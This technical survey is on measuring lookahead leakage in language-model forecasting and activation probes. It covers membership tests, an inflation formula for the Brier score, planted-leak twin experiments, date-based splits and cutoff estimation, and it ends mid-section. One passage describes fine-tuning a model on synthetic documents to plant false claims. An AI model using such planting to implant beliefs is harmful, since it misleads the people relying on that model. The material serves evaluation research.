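The first version of the paper reported that filtering forecasts with these scores greatly improved a trading strategy. The second version withdraws that claim, partly because the first version applied transaction costs to the competing strategies but not to its own. The reasons the scores seemed to work are useful to anyone who wants to flag forecasting questions.

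One reason was circularity in the composite score, which combined the five scores with the distance between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff. The label to predict was whether the date came before the cutoff, so the distance alone gives an AUROC of 1.000, whether or not the model remembers the outcome.

Differences between models were also misleading. Roy and colleagues held the date fixed and tested whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had that date in their training window. Raw loss had an AUROC of 0.99. But some models assign higher loss than others to almost any text, and at a given date the model's identity nearly determines the label, so loss could predict the label by distinguishing the models. After normalization within each model, the average AUROCs of the five scores ranged from 0.487 to 0.537, which is chance level.

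One model, TinyLlama, still reached an AUROC of 0.93 when evaluated alone, but this probably reflects gradual changes over the years rather than memory. The AUROC fell to 0.79 for dates within twelve months of the cutoff, 0.43 within six and 0.38 within three. If memory were the cause, dates just before and just after the cutoff should be easy to tell apart, since they differ in little except whether the model was exposed to them in training.

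These failures also occur outside finance. Roy and colleagues cite work by Das and others in which classifiers that never query the language model beat membership inference on nine published datasets. The supposed members and non-members differed in ways visible in the text itself.

Even a reliable membership test would not directly show whether a model knows an outcome, since the model may have learned it without seeing the forecasting question. The templates also don't state what happened next. These seven models may therefore remember something about share prices despite the chance-level results, and the scores can't be used to determine whether they do.

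### Reading familiarity from activations

A probe could in principle flag a question by detecting that the event is familiar to the model. Kazei tested a similar idea with 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 concern obscure facts from before it, and 488 concern later events. Kazei took Qwen3-1.7B's activations at the last token of each prompt, reduced them to 16 dimensions, and trained a linear probe at every layer.

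The best probe distinguished questions from before and after the cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 94.0%, and one that used simple features such as length and the year mentioned reached 95.2%. Nearly every question about later events names a year. The activations added 3 points over the simple features, and Kazei treats the result as a check that the dates in the questions work as a cue rather than as evidence about the model's internal state.

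Another problem is that 107 of the 488 answers labeled "later" were already true before the stated cutoff, according to their own recorded dates. A probe can match such labels by detecting the type of question.

A forecasting researcher can tell from the recorded resolution date whether a question resolved before the cutoff, so a probe would be more useful for finding which of the exposed outcomes the model has stored. Kazei's probes for correct answers come closer to doing this, since a factual question mostly tests whether the model has the fact.

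| Predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B answers correctly | Best baseline without activations | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

The baseline in the first two rows also includes the annotator's label for how obscure the question is, which makes it harder to beat than a text-only baseline. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. Without the baselines, 82.4% would have looked respectable next to the 70.0% from always predicting that the answer is wrong.

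The result does not hold for every model. On two public sets of trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 25 and 21 points to the best baseline, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Researchers can therefore tell from some models' activations whether the model has learned a fact, but they can't assume this will work for a particular model.

Every such probe needs a text-only baseline, which is a simple classifier trained on the words of the same questions with the same labels and test folds. The researcher reports how far the probe outperforms it. The forecasting probe needs the same comparison, with a baseline that uses the whole prompt, including any news articles. Otherwise a probe may appear to forecast when it has only learned that questions containing "before 2023" usually resolve to no. Beating the baseline doesn't prove that the probe is forecasting, because an outcome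 the model remembers is also in the activations and not in the text.

### Using the flags with a forecasting probe

Asking the model for the outcome directly is the most practical way to flag individual questions. The researcher rewrites each forecasting question as a recall query that allows only "yes", "no" or "unknown" and includes no news in the prompt. A question is flagged if the combined probability of "yes" and "no" exceeds a threshold. If the model answers "unknown" whenever it sees a late date, questions that resolved after the cutoff are poorly suited to setting that threshold. Invented events dated before the cutoff would be better, because the model cannot remember them and their dates should not trigger an "unknown" answer.

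A question should be flagged whenever the model gives a confident answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the model guesses confidently on 100 questions and gets 50 right by luck. Discarding those 50 as "remembered" leaves only the 50 it got wrong. If the probe picks up the same guesses, it will score far below chance on them.

A researcher can drop the flagged questions from the training set, the test set or both. Another option is to keep them and report the probe's scores on flagged and unflagged questions separately. Comparing the two scores shows how much better the probe does where the model seems to remember the outcome, although famous events may also be easier to forecast, which could explain part of the difference.

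The earlier example with two signals shows how much leakage remains when a flag is imperfect. The model remembered 60% of exposed outcomes, and the probe was right 95% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the rest. Suppose a flag catches 80% of the remembered questions and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Of 1,000 exposed questions | Remembered | Not remembered | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
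| Flagged | 480 | 40 | 93% |
| Not flagged | 120 | 360 | 72.5% |

Dropping the flagged questions removes more than half of the sample and lowers the probe's accuracy from 83% to 72.5%. That is still higher than its 65% accuracy on questions whose outcomes the model doesn't know, because the model already knows the outcomes of a quarter of the remaining questions.

The detection rate of real flags is unknown, and they might miss a memory because the recall query is a different prompt from the forecasting question. As He notes, a headline can bring back an outcome that the name and date alone did not, and the model may also recall an outcome when asked without using it in its forecast. His proposed check is to hide the company's name and see whether the forecast moves away from the recalled direction. The check works only if the model can't guess the name, but in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained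 Language Models* a model identified 70% of companies from earnings-call excerpts with the name removed.

A recall query also tests only for the outcome, so it misses evidence leakage. A model that has learned about the layoffs but not the recession can truthfully answer "unknown". A probe may also detect an outcome that the model does not state.

Leakage can occur without any text from after the as-of date. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* gives the example of a training corpus that contains only news about companies that survived to some later year. The choice of companies carries information about the future, but a recall query would find no remembered outcome.

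## How far leaked outcomes inflate a forecasting score

A researcher who has flagged a quarter of the test questions as remembered still does not know how much remembering them changed the score. The model may have adjusted those forecasts slightly or simply given the remembered answer, and some of the questions may have been easy to forecast anyway. Zhang and Stadie derive a formula for the leak's effect on the Brier score and test it on models in which they planted the leak themselves. They score the models' outputs rather than predictions from probes.

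### The inflation law

Let H be the honest forecast, the probability the model would give without the leaked information, and let Y be the outcome (1 or 0). The formula assumes that the leak moves the forecast some fraction w of the way from H to Y:

P = (1 − w)H + wY.

If w is 0 nothing has leaked, and if w is 1 the forecast equals the outcome. Subtracting Y from both sides gives

P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y).

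The leak therefore shrinks the error by the factor 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)². Write b₀ = (H − Y)² for the honest Brier score on the question. The leak lowers it by

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

Suppose the forecast without leakage is 0.4, the event happens, and the leaked outcome gets a weight w of 0.5. The forecast rises to 0.7 and the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Perfect memory of the outcome (w = 1) would lower the score to 0, so a weight of 0.5 gives 75% of the full improvement. A weight of 0.3 gives 51%. These shares exceed w because the Brier score squares the error, so halving the error cuts the score to a quarter.

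The 75% reduction applies when every forecast moves halfway to the outcome. If the model has memorized half of the outcomes perfectly and none of the rest, the average w is also 0.5, but the reduction is only 50% when the questions are equally hard. Using the average w in the formula therefore overstates the inflation when memorization varies across questions.

Other scores respond differently. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, such as programming problems, Zhang and Stadie show that the expected gain is proportional to w, so halving w halves the gain. AUROC can rise faster than the Brier score improves. In the earlier set of four forecasts, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the first and third events happened. A w of 0.25 raises the 0.4 to 0.55 and lowers the 0.7 to 0.525, which makes the ranking perfect, while the Brier score falls from 0.225 to 0.127. Once w reaches 0.5 on every question,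 the AUROC is 1 for any honest forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, because every event that happened has a forecast above 0.5 and every other event has one below.

The formula also assumes that leaks only help. If leaked text points the wrong way, w is negative, and the leak does more harm than an equally strong helpful leak does good. A w of 0.2 reduces b₀ by 36%, whereas a w of −0.2 increases it by 44%.

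### Surprising events with heavy coverage

The saving is the product of two factors, so it is large only when both are large. If the honest forecast for an event is 0.9 and the event happens, b₀ is 0.01, and even perfect memory can save no more than that. If the forecast is 0.1 and the event happens, b₀ is 0.81, and a faint memory with a w of 0.2 saves 0.29. But w stays near zero for a surprising event that left almost no text for the model to remember. The inflation should therefore be largest for events like an unexpected bank failure, which few people predicted and newspapers then covered widely. Zhang and Stadie conclude that an average contamination rate is the wrong thing to report, since two test sets with the same share of remembered outcomes can have very different inflation.

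A well-calibrated forecaster's score averages 0.25 on toss-ups but only 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so for the same w, leakage can improve the score about five times as much in a backtest full of toss-ups as in one full of 5% events.

A researcher cannot correct a score with the formula alone, because w is unknown. A Brier score of 0.09 could involve no leakage, or it could be a score that would have been 0.36 without leakage, with a w of 0.5. Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from skill.

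### Planting the leak

Measuring w requires the honest forecast, so Zhang and Stadie built two models that differ only in whether outcomes leaked into their training. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Both copies were trained on about 95 million tokens of text, mostly Wikipedia articles, with news-style documents about forecasting questions mixed in. For one copy, the documents included the outcomes. For the other, Zhang and Stadie removed the outcomes and kept the rest. They checked the documents with a separate language model, which had to be able to answer the question from the full version but not from the scrubbed one.

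Both copies learned the same background about the period, so comparing them cancels the recency effect, in which a model can legitimately forecast better because it knows more about the months before an event.

The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and had resolved before April 2026, which served as a simulated cutoff. Zhang and Stadie started with 1,103 questions and dropped those that the original model answered correctly with more than 85% confidence, leaving 988. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. After training, they read each model copy's forecast from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next words.

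The inflation is the scrubbed copy's Brier score minus the leaked copy's. It was about 0.01 for questions with one document, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. For questions without documents it was −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the gain came from the documents about each question and not from a general benefit of the training.

The training's one general effect was to lower the leaked copy's forecasts, because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". Its probability of yes fell by about 0.09 to 0.10 relative to the scrubbed copy's, even on 543 later questions that no document covered. This barely worsened the score on the earlier questions, fewer than a fifth of which resolved to yes. On the later questions, 36% of which resolved to yes, it worsened the Brier score by 0.028, even though the leak improved scores on exposed questions.

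Zhang and Stadie also estimated w from how far the leaked copy's forecasts had moved toward the outcomes. They got 0.24, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.42 for 1, 4, 16 and 64 documents. The one-document result fits the formula badly. Their predictions by difficulty imply an average Brier score of roughly 0.15 without leakage, so a uniform w of 0.24 should have lowered the score by about 0.06, but it fell by only 0.01. Part of the discrepancy may come from the lean toward "no", which counts as movement toward the outcome on most questions. Patchy memory would also make the drop smaller.

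### Difficulty, and where the law overshoots

Zhang and Stadie next sorted the questions by the scrubbed copy's error, which stands in for b₀. With 64 documents, the inflation grew from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula's predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for three of the five groups at that dose, and for four of the five with sixteen documents. The largest miss was in the hardest fifth, where the formula predicted too much. The same pattern appears when they divide the questions into thirds:

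| Questions, by scrubbed copy's error | Observed inflation, 64 documents | Predicted with w = 0.33 | w that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.55 |
| Middle third | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| Hardest third | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.18 |

The predictions use the w estimated from 16 documents. The estimate for 64 documents is higher and would make the predictions overshoot even further in the hardest third, where Zhang and Stadie treat the formula as an upper bound.

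Inflation grows with difficulty partly because the questions were sorted by the scrubbed copy's Brier score. If that score was 0.01, the other copy can improve on it by at most 0.01, while a question the scrubbed copy got wrong by chance falls in the hardest group and leaves the other copy plenty of room to do better. Zhang and Stadie therefore repeated the analysis using how uncertain human forecasters were beforehand, which does not depend on the outcome. With 64 documents, the inflation was then 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the least to the most uncertain third. With 16 documents, it was −0.001 in the most uncertain third, compared with a predicted 0.125.

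They think this agrees with the first analysis, because the shortfall is again in the hardest third. But the growth has disappeared. The experiment supports the claim that leakage helps most on questions the model would otherwise have gotten badly wrong, but it does not show that a researcher can find those questions in advance by looking for uncertain ones.

A possible reason for the overshoot is that a memory acts on the odds. Suppose it multiplies the odds of the true outcome by k, and let q be the honest probability of what actually happened. A little algebra then gives

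w = (k − 1)q / (1 + (k − 1)q),

so w is no longer constant and shrinks as the outcome gets more surprising. For k = 4:

| Honest probability of what happened | w | Brier saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The decline in w resembles the one in the experiment, although Zhang and Stadie did not test this explanation. If it is right, leakage inflates scores most for moderately surprising outcomes, because a model that gave an event a near-zero probability needs a very strong memory of the outcome to change its forecast.

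### Evidence from pretraining

The twin experiment used one base model and continued training, so its values of w may not apply to memories from pretraining. For evidence on pretraining, Zhang and Stadie used models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch for *Hubble*. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same web text, but inserted extra material into one model's copy, including benchmark questions with their answers. They randomized how often each question appeared, from 0 to 256 times. The inserted material made up 0.016% of the larger, 500-billion-token corpus.

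For each model in the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on that corpus, Zhang and Stadie averaged the published accuracies over four benchmarks. They subtracted the clean model's average from the other model's and corrected for a gap of about two points on questions that appeared in neither corpus.

| Copies in the training text | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
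| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The clean model's accuracy differed by up to five points between these groups, so the first two rows are less certain than the rest. The reanalysis shows that more exposure during pretraining produces more inflation. It cannot test the w(2 − w) factor, which is specific to the Brier score. The questions also have no dates and are not forecasting questions.

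The counts do not carry over to other models either. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, and that larger models needed fewer copies. In their 1-billion-parameter models, text they inserted only during the first quarter of training left no measurable memory at the end, while text inserted only during the last quarter left a stronger memory than text spread throughout. Planted documents in a LoRA run all arrive after pretraining, so 64 of them may leave a stronger memory than 64 articles scattered through the pretraining text, although a major event generates far more than 64 articles.

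The form of the text can matter as much as the count. Models that had seen paraphrased questions from the MMLU benchmark failed to answer the originals, but models that had seen paraphrased biographies could answer new queries about the people in them, much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. News coverage is probably more like the biographies than the MMLU questions.

### From model outputs to an outcome probe

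None of these experiments used a probe, but the algebra applies to any probability. For an outcome probe, P is the probe's output, and H is the output of a probe trained on the same questions with activations from a model that never saw the leaked text. Partial memory should therefore inflate a probe's Brier score by the same factor, w(2 − w). The values of w from the twin experiment do not apply to probes.

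Leaked outcomes may well inflate the score of a probe trained on exposed questions more than the score of the model's own answers. This is an inference from Zhang and Stadie's interpretation of w as the product of three factors: whether the model has absorbed the fact, whether it can use the fact in its answer, and how directly the fact settles the question. The first and third are the same for the model's answer and for a probe on its activations. The second can differ, because training on exposed questions rewards the probe for using whatever the model has memorized.

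The earlier example with two signals, whose strengths are invented, shows how large the difference could be. Its memory signal multiplies the odds by 19 when present. By the formula for k, this gives a correct memory a w of 0.92 when the honest signal was right and 0.86 when it was wrong, compared with at most 0.42 in the twin experiment.

Tests of a model's outputs can miss things it has memorized. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under made-up usernames and asked a model to match users with descriptions of their personalities. The model performed close to chance when given a username and asked to choose among ten descriptions, but it picked the right username up to 34% of the time when given a description. They therefore treat every such test as a lower bound on what a model has memorized. A probe can recover some of what the outputs miss. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose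 among a model's sampled answers, which increased the number of correct answers by a relative 12% over the model's default answers.

w could also be smaller, because a probe typically reads one layer at one position, where the outcome may not be linearly readable, whereas the model's answer draws on all layers and sometimes on a chain of reasoning.

The formula does not apply directly to a correctness probe, because leakage also changes the labels. If memory raises the model's accuracy from 65% to 95%, the Brier score of a probe that always returns the average accuracy improves from 0.228 to 0.048, even though the probe does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

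### A planted-leakage test for probes

Planted text can affect the activations that probes read. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Some claims concerned events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Linear probes often could not tell the planted claims from things the model really knew, except when a claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. But these probes classified statements as true or false rather than forecasting events, and 40,000 documents is far more than 64.

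To measure w for a forecasting probe, a researcher could adapt the twin experiment. The questions should resolve after the base model's release, because a probe might detect an outcome that the model's answers do not reveal. Zhang and Stadie instead kept questions on which those answers were wrong or uncertain. Using equal numbers of yes and no outcomes would avoid the lean toward "no". The researcher would then train one outcome probe on each copy's activations, test both on held-out questions, and calculate w from the gap between their outputs. The researcher would also calculate w from the copies' "Yes" and "No" probabilities. If the inference is right, w will be larger for the probe than for these probabilities at the same number of documents.

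The documents should state the wrong outcome for a random half of the test questions. On those questions, a probe that relies on memory would predict the false outcome, while one that forecasts from other information would still tend to predict the true one.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces unrelated to remembering a particular outcome. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on synthetic documents biases a model's activations toward the documents' subject, and that using fewer documents or more unrelated text reduces the bias. The probes on the two copies should agree on questions without documents, so disagreement on those questions would reveal such an effect.

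The researcher should also train a second probe on the leaked copy, using only questions without documents, and test it on questions with documents. A w near zero would mean that memories have their own direction in the activations, while a w as high as the first probe's would mean that memories share a direction with ordinary beliefs.

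## Splitting the questions by date

Sorting questions by resolution date takes almost no effort and works with any probe, whereas planting leaks requires retraining a language model twice. How well sorting works depends on which side of the knowledge cutoff the training and test questions fall. The table shows the probe's accuracy under four designs in the earlier example with two signals, one from the model's judgement and one from its memory.

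| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy in the example | What a good score establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, drawn at random | Exposed, drawn at random | 83% | The activations predict the labels, through memory or judgement |
| Exposed, earlier | Exposed, later | 83% | The same, and the learned pattern still works some months later |
| Exposed | Clean | 62% | The probe can forecast outcomes that the model cannot have memorized |
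| Clean, earlier | Clean, later | 65% | The same, for a probe that had no remembered outcomes to learn from |

A time-ordered split does not prevent cutoff leakage if all the questions resolved before the language model's cutoff. Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2024, and a researcher trains a probe on questions from 2023 and tests it on questions from 2024. This imitates real use, in which a probe learns from past events and then forecasts new ones. It also prevents later training questions from revealing test answers, as a January question naming the new president would for a question about the November election. But the language model had already read about both years before the researcher trained the probe. The probe learns from the 2023 questions to rely on the model's memory of outcomes, which is just as accurate for 2024.

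Training a probe on exposed questions and testing it on clean ones gives a score that isn't inflated by the model's memory of the test outcomes. A low score may mean that the probe relied on memory, but the later questions may also have been harder or about different subjects. A researcher can narrow down the cause by training a second probe on the same number of clean questions and testing both probes on the same later questions. Because the test is the same, neither its difficulty nor the model's knowledge of the test period can explain a difference between the two scores.

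A probe can score lower when trained on questions resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff simply because those questions are older. To check this, the researcher trains a text-only classifier once on each of the two training sets. If its score also drops with the older set, by about as much as the probe's, the age of the questions is a more likely cause than the model's memory of their outcomes.

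This comparison needs many clean questions. In the example, the two probes pick different answers on 10% of questions, and an 80% chance of detecting the three-point gap in accuracy requires about 860 test questions. About 210 are enough to detect the difference in Brier score, which also penalizes the overconfidence that the memory signal causes. Both numbers assume independent questions, but real questions often overlap.

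### Making the split

For example, a researcher using Qwen3-8B, which was released in April 2025, with questions up to the end of that year could split the questions as follows.

1. Sort the questions by resolution date, not by the date on which someone wrote them. If the score is meant to describe forecasts from a particular as-of date, that date should also come after the cutoff.
2. Leave a gap around the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie discard questions that resolve less than 30 days after it. This removes some questions with late resolution dates, and some whose outcome was already obvious before the cutoff, such as an election with decisive polls.
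3. Keep all questions about one event together. "Will Svyrydenko become prime minister by 17 July?" and "Will the current prime minister still be in office on 1 August?" have nearly the same answer, so a probe that trains on one has a head start on the other. If an event has questions on both sides of a boundary, the simplest solution is to drop them.
4. Divide the clean questions by time, for example June to September for training, October for validation, and November and December for testing. Training questions should resolve before the as-of dates of the test questions, because otherwise the probe learns from events that a forecaster could not yet have known about.
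5. Choose the layer, token position and regularization (the penalty on large weights) on the validation questions, and score the test questions once.

Repeated runs of the same question also belong in the same split. For one set of probes, Sarfati and colleagues used three completions for each of 3,945 training questions. They selected the probes on separate validation questions and reported results on a third set.

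With only a few hundred clean questions, the researcher may have to train on exposed ones. The clean questions are then best saved for validation and testing, because a layer chosen on exposed questions may be the one that best encodes memorized outcomes.

Splitting by date can also mislead when the model has been tuned on forecasting questions. The forecasting models in Sarfati and colleagues' study were trained on the training split of the question set the study used. For such a model, every question in that split is exposed, whatever its resolution date.

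### Where the cutoff lies

Splitting the questions by date requires a cutoff date, but developers usually give only a month. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Zhang and Stadie could find only a year. Post-training can also add text newer than the stated cutoff. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts on resolved events, therefore treats the disclosed cutoff as a reproducible stand-in for the real one.

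A model's real knowledge cutoff may not be a single date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated a separate "effective cutoff" for each source in a model's training data by testing the model on successive versions of the same documents. These dates differed between sources and were often far from the reported cutoff.

*LLMLagBench* finds similar unevenness over time. It tests models on 1,713 questions about news events, grades the answers from 0 to 2 and looks for dates at which the average score drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its developer, Anthropic, gives a cutoff of January 2025, which fits the second drop but doesn't reveal the first. The model also declines to answer more often after February 2023, so part of the first drop may come from refusals rather than missing knowledge,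 and a probe might still find outcomes that the model won't state.

Training text can also stop covering a particular subject before the model's stated cutoff. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The latest ones they found date from 2 November 2022, about a year before the cutoff given in the model's documentation. Questions about interest rates in 2023 may therefore leak less than questions about elections, though the training text could still include newspaper reports of the Fed's decisions.

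In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) use verb tense to estimate the cutoff of a base model (one without post-training), which requires no list of events. They give the model prompts such as "In 2019 there" and compare the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". The estimate is the first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future. Across 13 base models, it is off from the documented cutoff by 0.85 years on average, or by 0.75 years in a version that also names the month. Cheng and colleagues' method, which looks for the version of a document to which the model assigns the highest probability, is off by 2.71 years.

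More than half of the monthly version's error comes from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose cutoff it puts in 2029 instead of 2023. The other twelve estimates are off by about five months on average. However, eight of the thirteen are too early, including those for all three Llama models, which are each eight months early. Early estimates are more dangerous than late ones because they label exposed questions as clean.

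Because the cutoff is this uncertain, splitting the questions by two dates is safer than using one. Clean questions should resolve after the model's release, and questions counted as exposed should resolve before the earliest credible estimate of the cutoff. For Llama-3.3-70B, *LLMLagBench* detects the last drop in September 2023, Meta states a cutoff of December 2023, and the release was in December 2024. Using the first and last of these dates excludes fifteen months of questions.

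### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

The difference between a probe's scores before and after the cutoff is an unreliable measure of leakage because of the recency effect. A model has a lot of information about the months just before its cutoff, but that information becomes outdated, so even a forecaster with no leaked answers may get worse over time.

Zhang and Stadie tested how badly splitting questions by date can mislead, using model outputs rather than probes. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, which left 332 to 767 questions per model. Because some periods are easier to predict than others, they defined the score as the crowd's squared error minus the model's. They then split each model's questions at the median date and subtracted the later half's average score from the earlier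 half's, as if testing for leakage.

Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which would usually suggest that they had memorized outcomes. The gap for the fifth, MiniMax-M3, was 0.017 and not significant, but its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie limited the questions for all five models to that period, starting in March 2026, the gaps were between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant.

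They take this as evidence that the documented cutoffs are right, since a model with later training data would have kept its gap. But this only rules out leakage within the shared period. If GPT-5's training data ran a few months past its documented cutoff of September 2024, the leaked questions would all fall before March 2026, and restricting the period would remove the gap anyway. So the experiment probably shows the recency effect, but it can't fully rule out leakage for models whose documented cutoff is earlier than the real one.

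The argument against before-and-after comparisons does not depend on this experiment, because Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate the two effects. Let g be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, negative for exposed questions, and let m(g) be the average Brier score that the researcher observes. Then

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g),

where m₀ is the score that the model would get from legitimate knowledge and L is the improvement from leakage. Assume that L is never negative and that it is zero after the cutoff. The recency effect is part of m₀, which may rise or fall with time in any way.

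After the cutoff, the researcher observes m₀ directly. Before it, only the difference between m₀ and L is visible. Pick any number t from 0 to 1 and suppose that, before the cutoff,

m₀ = m + t(1 − m) and L = t(1 − m).

Subtracting L from m₀ gives m for every choice of t, so all choices fit the data equally well. The average leakage can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and the average of 1 − m. The only step left in the proof is to check that no larger value is possible.

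A backtest might have an average Brier score of 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. If the score before the cutoff would have been 0.15 even without leakage, the recency effect explains the whole difference. If it would have been 0.20, leakage accounts for 0.05, and if it would have been 0.25, for 0.10. In principle leakage could account for as much as 0.85, but a score above 0.25 without leakage is hard to believe because always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. More questions would make the 0.15 more precise without narrowing this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, since the score before the cutoff might have been worse without it.

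The proof works for any bounded error, so it applies to a probe's forecasts as well as a model's. A probe trained on exposed questions may violate the assumption that L is zero after the cutoff, but dropping that assumption only adds possible explanations.

### A jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways out, both of which bring in information from outside the scores. Regression discontinuity uses the cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but its memory of outcomes ends where the training text ends. A sudden worsening at the cutoff is therefore evidence of leakage, while a gradual one is not. In symbols, the size of the jump is

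J = m(just after) − m(just before) = L(just before).

A jump in score at the cutoff is evidence of leakage only if the score would change smoothly there without leakage, the researcher knows where the cutoff is, and the questions on either side are comparable. If a benchmark switched from election questions to sports questions in the same month, the change of subject could produce a jump by itself. The method also needs questions close to the cutoff, and these are removed when a wide gap is left to protect a split from leakage.

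J measures leakage only at the boundary. Estimating leakage across all exposed questions requires extrapolating the leakage-free score backward from the clean side. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, the correction changed sign depending on the curve they fitted.

The jump J can understate leakage even at the cutoff. Events from the last weeks before the cutoff have generated less text than older ones, and some outcomes that become official after the cutoff are nearly certain before it. Both effects shrink the difference between questions resolved just before the cutoff and those resolved just after, so a jump of zero doesn't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

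Zhang and Stadie checked the method on the pair of models with planted leaks. Within 90 days of the simulated cutoff, the leaked copy's score worsened by 0.052 and the scrubbed copy's by 0.012. At a false cutoff 120 days earlier, the leaked copy showed no such worsening (−0.014), so the method had found the leak at the right date.

The 0.052 jump also overstated the leak, since comparing the two copies question by question shows that leakage improved forecasts by only 0.024 on average. Zhang and Stadie attribute 0.025 of the jump to memorized outcomes and 0.015 to the leaked copy's lean toward "no", which did more harm after the cutoff than before. The remaining 0.012 also appeared in the scrubbed copy. None of these parts is statistically significant alone. A probe whose memory signal misfires on clean questions could inflate the jump similarly.

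### A second model for comparison

The other remedy, difference-in-differences, measures the recency effect in a control model and subtracts it. Suppose a model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, a change of 0.05. On the same questions, the score of an older model, trained before any of the outcomes, rises from 0.22 to 0.24, a change of 0.02. If both scores would have changed equally without leakage, then leakage improved the first model's score before the cutoff by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and the adjusted score is 0.18. The control model can be less accurate overall, because any constant difference between the two models cancels.

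The control model needs a cutoff before the first question to be free of leakage on all of them. A model with a later cutoff may have been trained on outcomes from both sides of the target model's cutoff. It is still useful for comparing scores just before and after the target's cutoff, provided that its own leakage doesn't change abruptly there, but it can't be used to adjust the score for the whole backtest.

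The assumption of equal changes is the weak point, because a much older or weaker control model may know so little about any of the events that it has no recency effect to subtract. Zhang and Stadie give the example of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose estimated leakage was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither estimate is significant. They recommend choosing the control before looking at the result and checking that the two models' scores move in parallel during a period when neither is affected by leakage.

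With GPT-5 as the control, none of five models showed significant leakage. But the smallest effects these tests could reliably detect were between 0.046 and 0.098, so the tests would probably have missed a leak as small as the planted one, which averaged 0.024.

Zhang and Stadie did find one jump, for GPT-5.5. They compared it with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench before the questions resolved, rather than with a second model's backtest. Such forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. Relative to them, GPT-5.5's score was 0.078 better just before its documented cutoff of December 2025 than just after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

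There are reasons for caution about this result:

- Only 60 questions fall before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it.
- At dates where no jump should occur, the method still produced jumps of up to 0.048, and one of 0.030 at April 2026 was statistically significant.
- Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier should have left a jump of about 0.042, but the estimate was −0.017. Only 18 questions came before that date.
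- A comparison with backtests of two other models gave 0.034, which is not significant. Those models have January 2026 cutoffs and may remember some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leak.

The jump is larger than any at the false dates, so leakage seems the best explanation. But subtracting 0.078 from GPT-5.5's backtest score would be wrong, because the planted leak produced a jump about twice the leak's real size.

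Arunkumar and colleagues gave language models only a calendar quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. A small model whose training text ended in 2011 reached an AUROC of 0.64 over the years 2000 to 2024, and 0.60 on the quarters after its training text ended. Its guesses happened to match periods of stronger and weaker growth. An AUROC above 0.5 on exposed questions is therefore not by itself evidence of memory. The better baseline is the score of a model with no memory of the outcomes on the same questions.

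### Applying both methods to a probe

No published study appears to have used either method on a forecasting probe. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) comes close by collecting activations from passages of reasoning in which a model uses facts from after the as-of date, but it does this to steer the model's forecasts, not to measure leakage in a probe. The adaptation described below is untested.

To look for a jump at the cutoff in an outcome probe:

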